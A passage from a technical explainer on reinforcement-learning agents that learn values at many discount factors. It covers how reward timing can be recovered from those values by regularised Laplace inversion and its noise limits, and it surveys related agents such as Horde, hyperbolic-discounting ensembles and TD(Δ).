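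Negative rewards make these summaries misleading. On the right branch of the fork, the slope at γ = 0.9 is −8, even though the rewards come after 1 and 2 steps. The loss has a negative weight, so the slope is no longer an average of the delays. If the value itself is negative, its logarithm does not exist.

### Differences between values

Subtracting one value from another works with rewards of either sign. The difference between the values at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 is

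V(0.99) − V(0.9) = Σ (0.99^t − 0.9^t) E[r_t].

An immediate reward cancels out of the difference because it counts fully in both values, and a very distant one adds little because it counts for little in either. In between, a reward's weight in the difference rises to a peak of 0.71 at 25 steps, so the difference mostly reflects rewards in a band of delays around that point. In the example with two rewards, the difference is 0.87. The reward after 20 steps supplies 80% of that, but only 13% of the value at discount 0.9.

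Sherstan and colleagues give such a subtraction as an example of building a return whose weights do not shrink by a constant factor at each step. Other combinations of values produce other weightings, including hyperbolic discounting.

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, split a value into a series of these differences. With discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the value of the two rewards at 0.99 splits as follows:

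| Component | Delay with the most weight | From the reward after 2 steps | From the reward after 20 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(0.5) | 0 steps | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| V(0.9) − V(0.5) | 3 steps | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| V(0.99) − V(0.9) | 25 steps | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The three totals add up to 1.80, the value at 0.99. An agent can also learn each difference directly. If W is the difference between the values at 0.99 and 0.9, subtracting their two TD equations gives

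W(s) = E[0.09 V(s′, 0.9) + 0.99 W(s′)].

This has the form of an ordinary TD equation with a discount factor of 0.99, but with 0.09 times the next state's value at discount 0.9 in place of the reward.

The bands are wide. For 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is at least half its peak from about 5 to 103 steps ahead. Bringing the discount factors closer together narrows the band only a little. However close they are, the far half-peak edge is still more than 11 times as far away as the near one. The difference between the two values also shrinks, so errors in them affect it more. Narrower bands require combining more values. In the limit of very close discount factors, the difference has the same weights, up to a constant, as Post's formula with k = 1, and the higher derivatives in that formula correspond to combinations of three or more values.

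## How are reward times recovered from the values, and how precisely?

Values at three discount factors determine the rewards at three steps, but only if the values are exact. Learned values contain errors, and solving the equations greatly amplifies these errors. Suppose an agent expects a single reward of 1 at step 2. Its values at discount factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 should be 0.64, 0.81 and 0.9025. If the agent has learned 0.82 instead of 0.81, solving the equations exactly gives rewards of −1.52, 3.50 and −1.00 at steps 0, 1 and 2. The error of 0.01 in the middle value changes the reward at step 2 by 2, from 1 to −1.

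### Where the amplification comes from

To solve for the reward at step 2, we divide each value by the product of the differences between its discount factor and the other two. For 0.9, this product is 0.1 × (−0.05) = −0.005, so an error in its value is multiplied by 200. With discount factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, which are further apart, the product for 0.8 is 0.3 × (−0.15) = −0.045, so an error of 0.01 in its value changes the calculated reward at step 2 by only 0.22.

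Katz, Batenkov and Giordano (2025), in *Separation-free exponential fitting with structured noise*, quote a formula by Gautschi that extends this to matrices of any size. Applied to a bank of values, it gives the total error over all steps, ignoring signs. An error in the value at discount factor γ_i grows by the product, over all other discount factors γ_j, of

(1 + γ_j) / |γ_i − γ_j|.

For 0.9 in the first example, this is 1.8 × 1.95 / 0.005 = 702. Each term in the product is greater than 1, so adding a discount factor to recover one more step always increases the amplification. With nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the value at 0.5 produces a total error of about 39,000 over nine steps.

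Some errors distort the recovered rewards much less. Suppose the agent happened to see slightly large rewards at step 2, averaging 1.1 instead of 1. Its three values are then too high by 0.064, 0.081 and 0.090, far more than 0.01, yet inversion gives a reward of 1.1 at step 2 and nothing elsewhere, because a real extra reward of 0.1 at step 2 would change the values in the same way. Similarly, if an agent keeps a table for each discount factor, starts from zero and makes the same updates with the same learning rate in every table, its errors correspond to the rewards it happened to see.

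The harmful errors are those that no plausible reward sequence would produce. They arise when values at different discount factors are learned from separate experience or at separate learning rates, or when a neural network approximates the values. Katz and colleagues prove a related result for a different fitting problem, which is extremely sensitive to arbitrary noise but loses this sensitivity when the noise is itself a sum of exponentials with suitably spaced rates.

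### Singular values

The singular value decomposition (SVD) shows which features of a reward sequence can be recovered despite a given level of error in the values. It splits the matrix L, whose entries are γ^t, into pairs, each made up of a pattern of rewards over steps and the pattern of values it produces. Every reward sequence is a unique weighted sum of the reward patterns. L scales each pattern in the sum by its own singular value, σ, and exact inversion divides by σ. If σ is tiny, the reward pattern barely affects the values, and inversion greatly amplifies any error that resembles the matching value pattern.

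| Discount factors | Largest σ | Middle σ | Smallest σ | Greatest amplification (1 / smallest σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | 2.69 | 0.15 | 0.0019 | 540 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 | 2.43 | 0.42 | 0.020 | 50 |

With discount factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the reward pattern for σ = 2.69 is 0.64, 0.57 and 0.51, so it mostly reflects the total reward. The pattern for σ = 0.15 is −0.68, 0.12 and 0.72, which shifts reward from early to late. The pattern for σ = 0.0019 is 0.35, −0.81 and 0.47. Adding this last pattern to any reward sequence changes the values by only 0.0005, −0.0015 and 0.0010. If the values have errors of 0.01, they contain practically no information about how much of this pattern is in the rewards.

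Longer sequences have more patterns, and most of them are in this position. *The Bad Truth about Laplace's Transform* (Epstein and Schotland, 2008) gives the singular values for continuous time. The patterns are waves in the logarithm of the delay, and a wave of frequency ω has singular value √(π / cosh πω). This falls by a factor of almost 5 each time ω rises by 1.

| Frequency ω | Ratio of delays covered by one full wave | Singular value |
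|---|---|---|
| 1 | 535 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.0000004 |

A wave of frequency 3 goes through one cycle between 10 and 81 steps. With errors of around 0.01, little detail finer than this can be recovered. Epstein and Schotland credit much of this analysis to a 1978 paper by McWhirter and Pike.

### Truncation and Tikhonov regularisation

The standard remedy is to stop dividing by the tiny singular values. The calculation has four steps:

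1. Choose the steps at which rewards may arrive, from 0 up to some horizon, and fill in L with the weights γ^t.
2. Compute the singular values σ_i of L, with their value patterns u_i and reward patterns v_i.
3. Measure how strongly each u_i is present in the bank of values V, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results.
4. Multiply each of these amounts by a gain, and add up the reward patterns v_i in the resulting proportions.

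Exact inversion uses a gain of 1/σ for every pattern. Truncated SVD uses 1/σ for the patterns with the largest singular values and 0 for the others. Tikhonov regularisation replaces this sharp cut-off with the gain

σ / (α² + σ²),

where α is a setting. The gain is close to 1/σ when σ is much larger than α, half of 1/σ when they are equal, and close to 0 when σ is much smaller. It never exceeds 1/(2α), so with α = 0.05 no error can grow more than tenfold.

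The same formula follows from a different starting point. It gives the reward sequence r that minimises

‖L r − V‖² + α² ‖r‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The first term penalises a poor fit to the values and the second penalises large rewards. Tano and colleagues used this method for all the reward timelines in their paper.

For the agent that learned 0.82 instead of 0.81, the methods give these results:

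| Method | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact inversion | −1.52 | 3.50 | −1.00 |
| Truncated SVD, two patterns | −0.17 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Truncated SVD, one pattern | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Tikhonov, α = 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Truncation to two patterns and Tikhonov regularisation both put most of the reward at step 2, but they also put some at step 1, where there is none. The remaining error comes mostly from the regularisation. Even with the correct value of 0.81, the Tikhonov result would be almost the same (−0.11, 0.37 and 0.73). Both methods in effect assume that any pattern the values can't show is absent, which is wrong for a sharp, isolated reward.

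The right number of patterns or size of α depends on the errors. In *Fourier Method for Laplace Transform Inversion*, Iqbal (2001) tested McWhirter and Pike's expansion, a form of truncation, on a smooth function. The error was 0.057 with 16 terms, fell to 0.020 with 24, and rose to 0.030 with 48. The expansion misses real detail when it has too few terms and adds oscillations when it has too many. But Iqbal could tell that 24 terms worked best only by comparing the results with the correct function, which an observer of an agent does not have.

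If the observer knows roughly how large the errors are, a common rule is to raise α until the values computed from the recovered rewards differ from the observed values by about that much. In the example, the Tikhonov solution gives a difference of 0.013 (the square root of the sum of squares), close to the actual error of 0.01. If the size of the errors is unknown, the observer can plot this difference against the size of the solution for many settings of α. On logarithmic axes, the curve is often L-shaped, and its corner marks a reasonable compromise between the two. *Inverse Theory Methods in Experimental Physics* (Sternin, 2018) covers this method, called the L-curve, as well as truncation and Tikhonov regularisation.

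Regularisation affects distant rewards the most. Tano and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1 at steps 1 and 8. With exact values and α = 0, the inversion recovers both perfectly. With α = 0.0001, the peaks become lower and wider, especially the one at step 8. This happens because patterns with large singular values are concentrated at short delays, while the patterns needed to describe late rewards tend to have small singular values.

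Tano and colleagues use a larger set of learned values to correct the loss of height, but not the loss of sharpness. Their agent has many reward thresholds as well as many discount factors, and for each threshold it learns the discounted sum of a signal that is 1 whenever the reward exceeds that threshold. Inverting these sums gives the probability of each reward size at each delay. The probabilities at any one delay must add up to 1, so they can be rescaled to that total. An ordinary bank has only one value per discount factor, so it has no known total to use for rescaling.

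*Regularization of the inverse Laplace transform by Mollification* (Maréchal, Triki and Simo Tao Lee, 2023) replaces the second term's penalty on large rewards with a penalty on any detail that disappears when one smooths the sequence over the logarithm of time. It also gives a rule for choosing the amount of smoothing from the noise level. The method suits an agent whose rewards are spread out and, unlike Tikhonov's penalty, does not push the whole sequence towards zero, but it still blurs isolated rewards.

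### Post's formula

Post's formula uses the k-th derivative of the value with respect to s = −ln γ and needs no matrix or α. In the network of Tiganj and colleagues, each unit of the reconstructed timeline uses only a small group of neighbouring decay rates, which makes the scheme attractive as a model of the brain. The integer k acts as a regularisation setting, since a larger k gives a sharper timeline.

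A bank contains only values, so one has to estimate the derivatives from differences between neighbouring values. Each further derivative requires taking differences again, which shrinks the signal but not the errors. Suppose neighbouring values are spaced a tenth of s apart and have independent errors. For a single reward of 1, the table shows how small the errors must be to keep the typical noise in the result below a tenth of the peak.

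| k | Width of the blur, relative to the delay | Largest acceptable error in each value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.000006 |
| 8 | 33% | 0.00000005 |

The width is one standard deviation of the window of delays over which the formula averages, divided by the window's mean. Wider spacing between the values of s would reduce the noise, but the differences would then approximate the derivatives less accurately. Tano and colleagues found the method too sensitive to noise for learned values and chose the SVD instead.

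### Non-negative rewards and other constraints

An observer who knows something about the rewards can rule out many sequences that fit the values. The most common constraint is that no expected reward is negative. This rules out results with alternating signs, like the −1.52, 3.50 and −1.00 in the example, which is the pattern of the errors that inversion amplifies most. The non-negative sequence that best fits the values 0.64, 0.82 and 0.9025 is 0, 0 and 1.004, which is almost exactly correct and has no blur.

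This success depends on the reward being isolated. Suppose the agent expects 0.5 at each of the three steps, and its value at γ = 0.9 is again 0.01 too high. The best non-negative fit is then 0.11, 1.39 and 0. The total is right, but the even stream of reward now looks like a single large reward at step 1. A sharp peak in a non-negative solution is therefore weak evidence of a sharp peak in the agent's expectations. If the task includes penalties, the non-negative constraint is false, and a fit that uses it can't recover the gain of 50 followed by a loss of 50 on the right branch of the fork.

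Another option is to look for a sequence with few non-zero rewards. Berman, Levi and colleagues do this for nuclear magnetic resonance in *Laplace Inversion of Low-Resolution NMR Relaxometry Data Using Sparse Representation Methods*. The measured signal there is a sum of exponential decays, and the task is to find their rates. Assuming few rewards is reasonable for an agent that receives a reward only on reaching a goal. In a game that gives small rewards all the time, this method would produce false peaks for the same reason as the non-negative fit.

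### Trained decoders

One can also train a decoder on examples with known reward times instead of deriving the inverse from L. Tano and colleagues trained a linear decoder, a short list of weights that slides along the bank of values and produces one point of the timeline at each position. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error of the timeline. They smoothed the values heavily before training and started from weights similar to Post's formula, which worked much better than starting from random ones. The list was about a tenth as long as the bank, and the method loses half the list's length at each end of the timeline.

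This decoder gave reasonably good timelines, but Tano and colleagues found that the SVD was more reliable and needed less computation. This is unsurprising because a linear decoder of this kind can do little that the regularised inverse can't. They compared the two methods on their own small tasks, and they leave open whether decoders adapted to the noise in a particular task would do better.

A non-linear decoder can use much more information. Masset and colleagues trained a network to estimate the delay on simulated tracks. From its training examples, the network could learn that each track held exactly one reward and what errors in the values typically looked like. These are strong constraints, and nobody had to specify them explicitly.

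The drawback is that a trained decoder applies its constraints even when they no longer hold. A decoder trained on single rewards can only report a single delay, even when there are two rewards, and its output may not reveal the error. The fixed inverse, which Masset and colleagues applied to recordings from dopamine neurons, needs no training examples and treats every sequence the same way. Its blurred peaks at least indicate uncertainty. For an unfamiliar agent, one could use the fixed inverse first and trust a trained decoder only if its training tasks resemble the agent's own.

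### Why distant rewards blur

A reward at delay t has its value multiplied by e^(−st). This factor depends only on the product of s and t, so the values stay the same if the delay doubles and every s in the bank halves. For example, a reward after 10 steps produces the same values at time constants (1/s, close to the effective horizon) of 5, 10 and 20 steps as a reward after 20 steps produces at 10, 20 and 40. If the errors let us place a reward between 8 and 12 steps away, we can place one twice as far away between 16 and 24. The uncertainty is a constant percentage of the delay, or a constant distance on a logarithmic scale.

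*A new method for numerical inversion of the Laplace transform* finds that the width of a peak recovered by inverting a Laplace transform depends on the peak's position. The width doesn't depend on position for a peak recovered by inverting a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into sine waves.

Maréchal and colleagues give the exact form of the blur. Applying the Laplace transform twice has the same effect, after a simple rescaling, as blurring the rewards over the logarithm of time with a curve proportional to 1/cosh(x/2), where x is the distance on the logarithmic scale. The curve falls to half its peak height at delays 14 times shorter and 14 times longer than the true delay. Inversion has to undo this blur.

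How far the sharpening can go depends on the errors. If the values have errors of size ε and the observer will accept errors of size η in the answer, Epstein and Schotland show that the highest usable frequency is about

ω_max = (2/π) ln(√(2π) η/ε),

and that the finest detail on the logarithmic scale is about π/ω_max. Two rewards can be told apart only if the ratio of their delays is greater than about e^(π/ω_max). For η = 0.1, the formula gives:

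| Error in the values | Highest usable frequency | Smallest ratio of delays that can be told apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.0001 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.000001 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.0000000001 | 13.8 | 1.26 |

With errors of 0.001, a reward after 20 steps merges with any other that arrives before about step 49. Even values that are accurate to ten decimal places can't separate rewards at 20 and 24 steps. (For that last row, Epstein and Schotland print a frequency of 24 and a somewhat finer resolution, but their formula gives 13.8.)

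Scientists who measure decaying signals have reached the same conclusion. *Exponential analysis in physical phenomena* (1999), a review of methods for analyzing them, explains that two decays can be separated only if the ratio of their time constants exceeds a limit calculated from the signal-to-noise ratio. Here the value of each reward decays exponentially as s rises, at a rate equal to the delay, so the limit applies to the ratio of delays. *Determining the resolution of Laplace inversion spectrum* (2005) gives an approximate bound that is easy to compute, and Epstein and Schotland's estimate is consistent with it.

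Actual methods may fall well short of these limits. Epstein and Schotland tried to recover three equal spikes at 1, 2 and 4 from the sum of their transforms. Errors of 0.0002 should be small enough, by the formula, to separate delays that differ by a factor of 2, but in their test noise of 0.0000000001 destroyed all useful information. They say their algorithm is not well suited to spikes, and they had set it to keep very high frequencies, which made it especially sensitive to noise. With a smooth function and a much lower frequency cut-off, the result near a delay of 1 looked fine with noise of 0.0001 but was unusable with 0.01.

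The limits can also be too pessimistic, because they allow for rewards at any moment in an endless future. If an observer knows that rewards arrive only on whole steps and that none come after step 8, there are only nine unknowns. With the nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9, errors in the tenth decimal place would then have no noticeable effect on the recovered rewards, and neighbouring steps such as 7 and 8 would be easy to distinguish. But errors of 0.01 would still make exact inversion useless, so knowing this about the rewards is not enough when the values are only as accurate as those agents usually learn.

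More accurate values improve the recovered reward times only slowly. Maréchal and colleagues prove that, for a smooth function of limited size, the error in the recovered function is at most a constant divided by the fourth root of |ln ε|, where ε is the relative error in the transform. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers this bound by only 16%. The error for a particular reward sequence may be smaller, but no method can guarantee a much better bound without further assumptions.

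### Which discount factors to use, and how many

A low discount factor shrinks a distant reward too much to recover its timing. A high one barely shrinks a near reward, so the value reflects the reward's size but not its delay. A reward 20 steps away keeps between 5% and 90% of its value at discount factors from 0.86 to 0.995. For a reward 2 steps away, the range is 0.22 to 0.95. A bank of discount factors meant to time both rewards has to cover both ranges.

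Because precision is constant on a logarithmic scale, it is natural to make each time constant a fixed multiple of the one before. *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* calls this geometric series the optimal way to sample a Laplace transform, and Tiganj and colleagues space their units this way. However, Tano and colleagues report generally better results with discount factors evenly spaced in 1/ln γ, which gives equal differences between time constants instead of equal ratios. The table compares these rules with even spacing in γ itself, for five discount factors between 0.37 and 0.99.

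| Spacing | Time constants (steps) | Discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ratios of time constants | 1, 3.2, 10, 32, 100 | 0.37, 0.73, 0.90, 0.97, 0.99 |
| Equal differences of time constants | 1, 26, 51, 75, 100 | 0.37, 0.96, 0.98, 0.987, 0.99 |
| Equal differences of γ | 1, 1.5, 2.6, 5.5, 100 | 0.37, 0.52, 0.68, 0.83, 0.99 |

Equal differences in γ leave a large gap between horizons of 5.5 and 100 steps, and equal differences in the time constant leave one between 1 and 26. Tano and colleagues' practical finding comes from tasks that last only a few steps. Over a narrow range of time constants, the gap left by equal differences in the time constant is less of a problem, and the extra long horizons may help with the later rewards, which regularisation blurs most. For a bank that has to cover delays from 1 to 100 steps or more, equal ratios between time constants are better in theory.

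The theory also gives an estimate of how many discount factors are enough. Epstein and Schotland show that if a function contains no frequencies above ω_max, its values at points spaced by a ratio just under e^(π/ω_max) determine it completely. This is the same ratio as in the table of resolution limits. With errors of 0.001, time constants could be a factor of 2.4 apart, and nine of them would cover horizons from 1 to 1,000 steps. With errors of 0.000001, the ratio falls to 1.5, and about 19 are needed. Similarly, Katz and colleagues note that trying to recover rewards at more closely spaced delays than the errors allow only makes the answer unstable.

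Beyond that number, more discount factors can help only by averaging out errors. If the errors are independent, using a hundred times as many values reduces the errors' combined effect about tenfold. That improves resolution by at most one row of the resolution table, from separating delays that differ by a factor of 4.6 to separating delays that differ by a factor of 2.4. The heads of a single neural network share most of its parameters, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and adding heads should help even less.

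## How have agents learned and used values at many discounts?

Researchers have built agents that hold values at many discount factors to let robots predict their own sensor readings, to model how animals choose and, more recently, to help agents learn faster or adjust how far ahead they look. They rarely aimed to find out when an agent expects reward, but their designs determine which values an observer can use for this and how accurate those values are.

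### Robots that predict their own sensors

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) describes a system of many small learners, called demons, running in parallel on a mobile robot. Each demon learns one general value function and has its own rule for when the prediction ends. An ordinary laptop could run thousands of them in real time.

One demon predicted how many time steps the robot could keep driving forward before it hit an obstacle. Its signal was 1 at every step, and the prediction ended when the front proximity sensor passed a threshold, so the undiscounted sum was the number of steps. Another predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop, and its predictions adjusted as the experimenters moved the robot from carpet to a stand in the air and then to a wooden floor. Such demons predict a delay without inversion, but someone has to choose the event in advance.

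Demons with different policies predict different futures, so their values do not form a bank. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) describes a companion experiment in which the same robot did learn a bank. (Psychologists use "nexting" for the constant small predictions people make about what they will sense next.) The robot followed the wall of a small pen for over three hours while it learned 2,160 predictions about that one policy. The predictions covered 53 sensor readings and 487 of the features the robot computed from them, each at the discount factors 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875. At ten steps per second, the effective horizons were 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. Updating everything took 55 milliseconds per step, and most of the learning was over within 30 minutes.

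The robot passed a bright lamp on each lap, about every 40 seconds. Its 8-second prediction for a light sensor rose before the lamp came into view and fell before the light faded. A bright reading 4 seconds away keeps 60% of its weight at a discount factor of 0.9875, 13% at 0.95 and 0.01% at 0.8. The predictions should therefore rise one after another as the robot approaches the lamp, and their pattern at any moment roughly indicates how far off the lamp is. Averaged over 100 laps, the 8-second prediction closely matched the correct discounted sum, but it was much noisier on single laps, and an observer would have only a single lap to work from.

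### A vote among many discounters

People and animals discount roughly hyperbolically, but TD learning relies on using the same discount factor at every step. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, proposed that one brain could contain many exponential discounters. Their model consists of micro-agents, each with its own values and a discount factor drawn at random between 0 and 1. The micro-agents vote on what the whole agent does, each in proportion to the value it expects.

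A reward of 1 after t steps is worth γ^t to a micro-agent with discount factor γ. Averaged over all discount factors from 0 to 1, this comes to

∫ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t),

which is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1. A few dozen micro-agents already approximate it well.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested the model with a standard procedure from animal research. The agent chooses between a lever that gives a small reward after a fixed delay and one that gives a larger reward after an adjustable delay. The experimenter looks for the adjustable delay at which the agent presses both levers equally often. If the fixed delay grows by one step, the adjustable delay must also grow by one step to keep an exponential discounter's choices equal, but by two steps for a hyperbolic discounter when the larger reward is twice the smaller one. The simulated agent behaved like the hyperbolic discounter.

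This works over a chain of states only if each micro-agent keeps its own values. If they all share one value per state, each step multiplies that value by the average discount factor, 0.5. After ten steps, a reward of 1 would then be worth 0.001 instead of 0.09 (1/11), and the agent would discount exponentially.

An observer can't tell from the vote when the agent expects reward, because the vote reduces all the values to one number per action. The observer needs the micro-agents' separate values for that.

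### Why an uncertain risk leads to hyperbolic discounting

Discounting with a single factor amounts to assuming a known, constant risk that the agent will lose the ability to collect rewards. In continuous time, that risk is the hazard rate λ, and the agent can still collect a reward after time t with probability e^(−λt).

Peter Sozou asked in 1998 what an agent should do if it does not know the rate. It should weight each possible rate by its probability of being the true one, as *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, and average the resulting curves. If the probability density of λ is (1/k) e^(−λ/k), which makes low rates the most likely and has an average of k, the result is exactly hyperbolic:

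∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

The curve flattens because the longer an agent survives, the more likely it is to be in a safe world. Suppose the risk per step is either 1% or 20%, with equal probability. The agent's chance of surviving the first step is 89.5%. After it has survived 20 steps, the probability that it is in the safer world is 98.6%, so its chance of surviving the next step is 98.7%. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives the general rule for a family of beliefs that includes Sozou's. For Sozou's belief, the expected hazard after surviving for time t is k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.05, it starts at 5% per step and falls to 2.5% after 20 steps.

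This would explain a well-known inconsistency in human choices. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet would wait the extra day if the same sums were 365 and 366 days away. With k = 0.2 per day, the larger sum is worth $0.92 million in the first case, less than the $1 million, but about 10% more than the smaller sum in the second. An exponential discounter would prefer the same sum in both cases.

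### Building a hyperbolic value from exponential ones

Fedus and colleagues turned this argument into a method for neural networks. They look for weights w(γ) that combine exponential curves into the desired one. For hyperbolic discounting, these are

w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1),

since multiplying by γ^t and integrating from 0 to 1 gives (1/k)/(1/k + t), which equals 1/(1 + kt). Multiplying both sides by E[r_t] and adding up over all steps carries the result over from discount curves to values:

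Σ E[r_t]/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) V(γ) dγ.

The hyperbolic value is thus a weighted average of ordinary values, each of which an agent can learn by TD learning. An agent has only a limited number of these values, so it replaces the integral with a sum, weighting each value by w(γ) times the gap between its discount factor and the next.

Fedus and colleagues tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. In every episode the environment draws a new hazard rate from Sozou's distribution with k = 0.05, and the agent may die on the way. The table compares the true values of some paths with their values at γ = 0.975, which they had tuned to pick the best path.

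| Length of path | Reward at the end | True value | Value at γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.80 |

The shortest and longest of these paths are equally good, but the single discount factor gives the shortest more than twice the value of the longest. Over all paths, the mean squared error was 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.566 for the best single discount factor.

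The hyperbolic agent's advantage shrinks when its assumptions about the hazard are wrong. The error was 0.493 when k was set to 0.1, twice its true value, and 0.814 when k was set to half the true value, which is worse than the best single discount factor. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for a discount factor of 0.975.

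The error also depends on the largest discount factor in the bank. For k = 0.05, 18% of the total weight belongs to discount factors above 0.99, and 64% to those above 0.95. Capping the bank at 0.999 left the error at 0.002, but a cap of 0.99 raised it to 0.233 and a cap of 0.95 to 1.638. Designers often stop at 0.99 anyway because learning becomes unstable when the discount factor is close to 1.

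Schultheis and colleagues object that the method gives the agent one fixed value and policy per state, whereas its preferences should change as time passes. An agent that has survived for a while should discount the future less, even if it is back in the same state. For a given policy, the same bank of values could account for this change. After n steps, the probability of having survived is proportional to γ^n, so one would multiply the weight on each discount factor γ by γ^n and rescale the weights to add up to 1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lets the combination depend on when the agent makes the decision. Its agent learns the whole distribution of returns at each of several discount factors, not just the average, and recombines them at every step. The longer a run lasts, the closer the agent's effective discount factor comes to the largest one in the bank.

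### What improved the Atari scores

Fedus and colleagues then added ten discount factors, up to 0.99, to Rainbow, a strong Atari agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. The new agent chose actions using approximate hyperbolic values and did better than Rainbow on 14 of 19 games.

Unlike Rainbow, the hyperbolic agent learned values at many horizons and acted on a hyperbolic combination of them. A second version, trained to separate the effects of these two changes, learned all ten values but acted on only one, with an ordinary fixed discount factor. It performed nearly as well, so the benefit came from learning values at many horizons, and acting on the hyperbolic combination added little. This is unsurprising in games where the risk of dying does not vary at random from one episode to the next.

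Extra predictions can help even if the agent never acts on them, because all the heads share most of the network. To predict rewards at several horizons, the shared layers have to pick out features of the screen that matter soon as well as ones that matter later. Researchers call this kind of extra prediction an auxiliary task. Across 60 Atari games, the version that acted on a single discount factor scored higher than Rainbow in 39 and lower in 18. Some scores changed a lot. Seaquest rose from 11,800 to 65,000 points and Private Eye fell from 21,600 to 900, but with three runs per game, the individual results are not very reliable.

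An observer may therefore find that an agent has a bank of values simply because it helps the agent learn. But a head can improve the shared features even if its own output is inaccurate, so better scores are not evidence that the values are accurate enough to invert.

### Why a weighted average tolerates noise

The method that succeeded in Pathworld tolerates errors in the values much better than inversion does. Both methods compute a weighted sum of the values, but with very different weights. The weights for the hyperbolic value are all positive and add up to 1, because an immediate reward has to count exactly once. If no value is off by more than 0.01, their weighted average cannot be off by more than 0.01 either, and independent errors partly cancel.

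To recover a later reward, exact inversion needs weights that add up to 0, so that an immediate reward cancels out. In the earlier example with values at discounts 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the weights for step 2 are 67, −200 and 133. These weights are so large that a small error in the values caused a large error in the recovered reward.

A hyperbolic value averages an agent's values at many discounts. It summarizes the future broadly, as those values do, and depends little on the fine details that errors in them obscure. The reward at one particular step is such a detail. An agent's values can therefore be accurate enough for hyperbolic choice, or for any other use that only averages them, but far too noisy for reading when rewards will arrive.

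### Learning the differences between horizons

In Romoff and colleagues' TD(Δ), the agent directly learns the components of a value, which are the differences between values at successive discount factors. By default, each effective horizon is twice the one before, for example 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, so the designer has no new settings to tune.

Splitting a value into components with different horizons is meant to make long horizons easier to learn. A value at a high discount factor adds up many uncertain rewards, which makes its targets noisy. The short-horizon components settle sooner, and the longer ones can build on them. Each component can also have its own learning rate and its own number of real rewards to include before it relies on an estimate. Using fewer real rewards for the short horizons reduces noise, at the risk of some bias.

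The gain from TD(Δ) depends on choosing settings separately for each horizon. Romoff and colleagues prove that TD(Δ) gives exactly the same values as ordinary TD learning when the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, all components have the same learning rate, their settings for multi-step returns match, and the starting values are suitable. They report that TD(Δ) with settings tuned to each horizon learned faster in a small ring-shaped environment and scored better in Atari games with frequent rewards.

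Such an agent directly learns the differences between values at neighbouring discounts, which narrow down the delay until reward, so an observer need not subtract two large numbers with separate errors. But if the agent uses a separate learning rate for each horizon, an observer may infer the wrong delay from its values until they have converged.

### Agents that weight their horizons by state

The agents described so far act using fixed weights or a single discount factor. Samiei and colleagues let the agent learn which horizons to rely on in which states. Their agent keeps a table of action values for each of ten discount factors. It learns them with Expected SARSA, a form of TD learning whose target averages the next state's action values under the agent's own policy rather than taking the highest.

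A small gate network takes the agent's state and returns ten positive weights that add up to 1. The agent multiplies each table's action values by that table's weight, adds up the results for each action and usually takes the action with the highest total. Samiei and colleagues train the gate using the mixture's TD error, computed without discounting. If a step turns out better than the mixture predicted, the gate shifts weight towards the discount factors whose tables gave the action higher values. If it turns out worse, the gate shifts weight towards the others.

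The agent faced three tasks in a row, with 4,000 episodes of each. The most it could collect was 40 points in every task.

| Task | Goal | Best single horizons (steps) | Horizons the gate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Collect 40 rewards of 1 on a grid | 16 and 32 | Mostly 2 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | Reach a goal worth 40 and avoid lava cells that cost 0.1 each | 32 to 512 | 8 to 512 steps, except in two runs |
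| Four rooms | Reach a jackpot of 36 before it disappears, then collect eight rewards of 0.5 | 128, with 64 close behind | 128 in two runs, 64 in one, 32 in one, poor choices in five |

The agent scored between 36 and 40 points throughout, about as well as the best single discount factor for each task. The experimenters helped it by resetting its exploration at every switch and picking a suitable learning rate for each task by hand.

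In five runs of the third task, the gate put most weight on discount factors that do poorly on their own. (Samiei and colleagues report ten runs, but their breakdown for this task adds up to nine.) The agent still reached the jackpot every time, even when an agent with only the favoured discount factor fails to, but it collected the small rewards afterwards less consistently. Samiei and colleagues think the poor weights may partly explain this, though the agent may also have run out of time.

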